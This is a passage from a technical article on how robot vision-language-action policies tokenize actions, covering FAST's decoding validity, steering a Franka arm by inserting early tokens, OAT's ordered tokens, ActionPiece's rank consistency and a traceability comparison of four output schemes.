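Pertsch and colleagues also considered putting all the coefficients of one dimension before those of the next. Most merged tokens would then belong to a single dimension, making them easier to trace. They chose the interleaved order because predicting the overall shape of the movement first made the robot's behaviour more stable. Leaving out byte-pair encoding would also keep each token within one dimension, but the model would again have to predict hundreds of tokens.

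### Why some sequences can't be decoded

A chunk with $H$ timesteps and $D$ dimensions has exactly $HD$ coefficients. If token $T_i$ expands into $|e(T_i)|$ integers, a FAST sequence is valid only when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} |e(T_i)| = HD$$

Ordinary autoregressive decoding doesn't enforce this. In the example, a model that output a token for (0, 0) instead of (0, 0, 0) would produce seven integers, which the detokenizer couldn't arrange into two rows of four.

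Adding a zero at the end would restore the length but leave the −8 one place too early, where it would apply to the displacement instead of the gripper. The four displacements would change from about 0.1, 0.8, 1.7 and 2.4 centimetres to −0.7, 2.6, −0.1 and 3.1, so the gripper would jerk back and forth. Without the −8, the fingers would also open more gradually.

For this reason, Liu and colleagues argued in February 2026 that the robot should stop rather than execute a padded sequence. Their July study nevertheless padded or cut invalid sequences in simulation, where FAST's 70.2% success on LIBERO with PaliGemma2 suggests that damaging shifts were uncommon. On the physical robot, they rejected invalid sequences and queried the model again, which takes time.

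Software could also prevent the problem during decoding by counting the integers produced so far, blocking any token that would exceed the required total, and forbidding the end marker until that total is reached. Liu and colleagues object that such constraints change what the policy can output, but RT-2 restricts its vocabulary in a similar way. These constraints would guarantee a complete chunk, but not a safe one, because FAST's waves can add up to a command outside the bounds that binning imposes. A FAST policy therefore needs a separate limit on each command.

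### Steering a robot through its first tokens

The low-frequency tokens may be a better place to intervene than individual coordinates. Chan and Kao tested this in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (June 2026) on a Franka arm controlled by π0 with FAST tokens, without retraining the model. A person chooses a direction, such as left, and software converts it into joint velocities for a whole chunk and then into FAST tokens. The first few of these replace the model's own tokens, and the model completes the sequence.

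In one experiment, four blocks surrounded a bowl, and the instruction didn't specify which block to pick up. Chan and Kao inserted tokens for a movement towards one of the blocks and recorded how often the robot put that block in the bowl. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance to the block divided by the distance the gripper travelled.

| Tokens inserted | Intended block chosen | Path efficiency |
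|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.56 |

Random choice would pick the intended block 25% of the time, so one token had little effect, but two were enough to control the choice. The complete sequences had 8 to 36 tokens. With binning, a chunk of ten timesteps and eight dimensions would have 80 tokens, and the first two would set only two joint velocities at the first timestep. Inserting more FAST tokens made the path less direct, and the gripper sometimes overshot the block, because the model had less of the movement left to refine.

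Chan and Kao also inserted two tokens later in the sequence. The robot still put a block in the bowl, but was less likely to choose the intended one. They conclude that low-frequency tokens have more control over the direction of a movement. That fits how FAST works, but the design of the test partly accounts for the result. If the steering velocity is the same at every timestep, all its coefficients except the constant ones are zero, so its later tokens contain little information about direction. A token inserted after some of the model's own tokens may also set different coefficients from the ones it was made for.

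Steering could correct misunderstood instructions. Without it, the policy always picked the wrong object when told to pick up the green cube or the blue rectangular block. When steering inserted two tokens at a time, the policy succeeded every time on both instructions, and fewer than a quarter of the tokens in each run were inserted.

Seven people then steered the robot with a keyboard through two longer tasks. The first was to put a toy banana in a drawer and close it. Steering raised the success rate from 10.0% to 72.5% and cut the median completion time from 74 to 42 seconds. The second was to swap two sponges using a spare plate, which takes three moves. The policy can't remember earlier observations and never completed the swap by itself. With steering, average progress rose from 16.7% to 93.8%, where each correct move counts as a third of the task.

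Much of this improvement came from the people, who could see mistakes and remember where the sponges had started. The study compares steering only with the unaided policy, so it doesn't show that FAST tokens are easier to steer than binned ones. It does provide causal evidence that a person can redirect a complex movement by setting a few FAST tokens and leaving the details to the model. An auditor who wants to know where the arm was going may find those few tokens more useful than hundreds of joint velocities.

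### Tokens ordered from coarse to fine

Ordered Action Tokenization (OAT) also puts the general shape of a movement first, but it learns that order from data instead of using cosine waves. In the February version, Liu and colleagues compress 32 timesteps into eight tokens. An encoder network summarizes the whole chunk as eight groups of four numbers. OAT then rounds the first number in each group to one of eight levels and each of the other three to one of five. This gives 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 possible tokens. The rounding resembles binning, but the numbers it rounds are learned features of the chunk instead of displacements or rotations.

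A method called nested dropout creates the order. For each training example, the software keeps only the first $K$ tokens, with $K$ chosen at random, and hides the rest. A decoder network must reconstruct all 32 timesteps from what is left:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{a,K}\left[\lVert D(T_1, \dots, T_K, \text{hidden}, \dots, \text{hidden}) - a \rVert^2\right]$$

The first token is always visible, so training favours storing the most important information there, and later tokens add detail. Each slot can use information from earlier slots but not later ones, which matches the order in which the policy predicts them.

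A robot can therefore stop decoding early and still have a complete movement to execute. The table gives results for LIBERO-10, with inference times on an A100.

| Tokens decoded | Success | Time per chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 10.5 ms |
| 2 | 39.8% | 13.2 ms |
| 4 | 46.4% | 17.4 ms |
| 8 | 56.3% | 27.4 ms |

FAST took 114 milliseconds in the same test. When Liu and colleagues trained the tokenizer without nested dropout, the success rate with all eight tokens fell from 56.3% to 35.2%, so the order of the information matters as well as the number of tokens. On a physical arm, policies that decoded only one or two tokens often brought the ball close to the cup but failed to put it in.

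The July version uses 16 tokens with large models, and one variant predicts them in groups of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. With PaliGemma2, this variant took five passes instead of 16 and succeeded on 80.8% of LIBERO trials, compared with 79.7% when predicting one token at a time. Using the same groups with a tokenizer that hadn't been trained for them lowered success to 66.3%.

OAT is totally decodable, because its decoder turns any combination of tokens into a complete chunk, but it fails the three tests of traceability. Every token can affect all dimensions and timesteps, and the decoder is a neural network, so the effect of one token depends on the others. An engineer therefore can't split a command into fixed contributions from each token, as they can with FAST.

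Early decoding offers another way to investigate a movement. If a robot drops a cup, an engineer can decode the first token alone, then the first two, and so on, to see when the gripper opening appears. If it appears with the first token alone, the release was probably part of the overall movement from the start. This evidence can mislead, because the decoder fills in the missing detail. Training on squared error pushes the decoder towards an average of the chunks that share the same first tokens, so the coarse version can steer into an obstacle, as can happen with regression.

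### Keeping similar movements distinct

A tokenizer can reconstruct each movement fairly accurately and still lose the difference between two similar ones. Suppose two demonstrations place the gripper 4 millimetres apart because the cups stood in slightly different places. If the tokenizer moves each position 2 millimetres towards the other, the difference disappears, and at 3 millimetres each their order reverses. The policy will then adjust wrongly to the cup's position even if it predicts every token correctly.

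*ActionPiece*, published in September 2026, introduces a measure of this problem called physical rank consistency. For each chunk, the measure ranks the 32 most similar chunks in the data by their distance in position, rotation and gripper setting. It ranks the same neighbours again after every chunk has been tokenized and decoded. The score is the average correlation between the two rankings, and a score of 1 means the order hasn't changed.

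The paper's tokenizer compresses eight timesteps into 16 tokens. It uses residual vector quantization, in which one token selects the nearest vector from a learned list and the next encodes part of the remaining error. During training, the software picks a near and a far neighbour for each chunk, at the 5th and 95th percentiles of physical distance. If $D_{\text{near}}$ and $D_{\text{far}}$ are the distances between their learned representations, an extra loss term is

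$$L_{\text{rank}} = \log\left(1 + e^{D_{\text{near}} - D_{\text{far}} + 0.1}\right)$$

This term is large when the near neighbour's representation is further away than the far neighbour's. A similar term applies to the tokenizer's probabilities of assigning chunks to tokens. The table compares versions with and without these terms. LIBERO-Plus changes the camera, lighting, layout and other conditions from those in training.

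| Tokenizer training | Rank consistency | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither term | 0.902 | 90.9% | 60.4% |
| Representation term | 0.947 | 93.8% | 65.4% |
| Assignment term | 0.916 | 92.9% | 62.4% |
| Both terms | 0.953 | 94.8% | 68.8% |

Success rose with rank consistency in these four versions. Across 55 tokenizer evaluations, rank consistency also correlated more strongly with success (0.68) than reconstruction accuracy did (0.54). The ablation makes it more plausible that preserving the order caused the better results, though these correlations don't show that it did.

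The ranking of other tokenizers is less settled. In the same study, FAST reached 92.1% on LIBERO and OAT 86.1%, but Liu and colleagues found OAT ahead of FAST with both of their large models. The two teams used different models and chunk lengths, and each team's own tokenizer came first in its comparison, so a developer can't rely on either ranking alone to choose between FAST and OAT.

ActionPiece gives the decoder better distinctions but doesn't make the tokens easier to trace. The decoder still combines all 16 tokens to produce the whole chunk, so ActionPiece fails the same three tests as OAT. Binning needs such training less because its rounding errors are usually too small to change which movements are close together.

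### Four ways to output a chunk

When a model outputs continuous values instead of tokens, each number belongs to a known dimension and timestep, and an engineer can change it without changing the others. In that sense, continuous outputs pass all three tests, though a probability for each value usually isn't readily available. The same is true of models that use FAST or OAT tokens only during training, so compression doesn't reduce their traceability.

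In the table, the tests apply to the numbers themselves where there are no tokens. Lengths are for 32 timesteps of LIBERO with seven action dimensions.

| | Binning | FAST | Ordered tokens (OAT) | Continuous outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position: place identifies one dimension and timestep | yes | no | no | yes |
| Value: readable without the other tokens | yes | no | no | yes |
| Locality: one change alters one command | yes | no | no | yes |
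| Total decodability | yes, with the right number of action tokens | no, unless software constrains decoding | yes | no decoding needed |
| Length | 224 tokens | 44 to 48 tokens on average | 8 or 16 tokens, or fewer for a coarse version | no action tokens |
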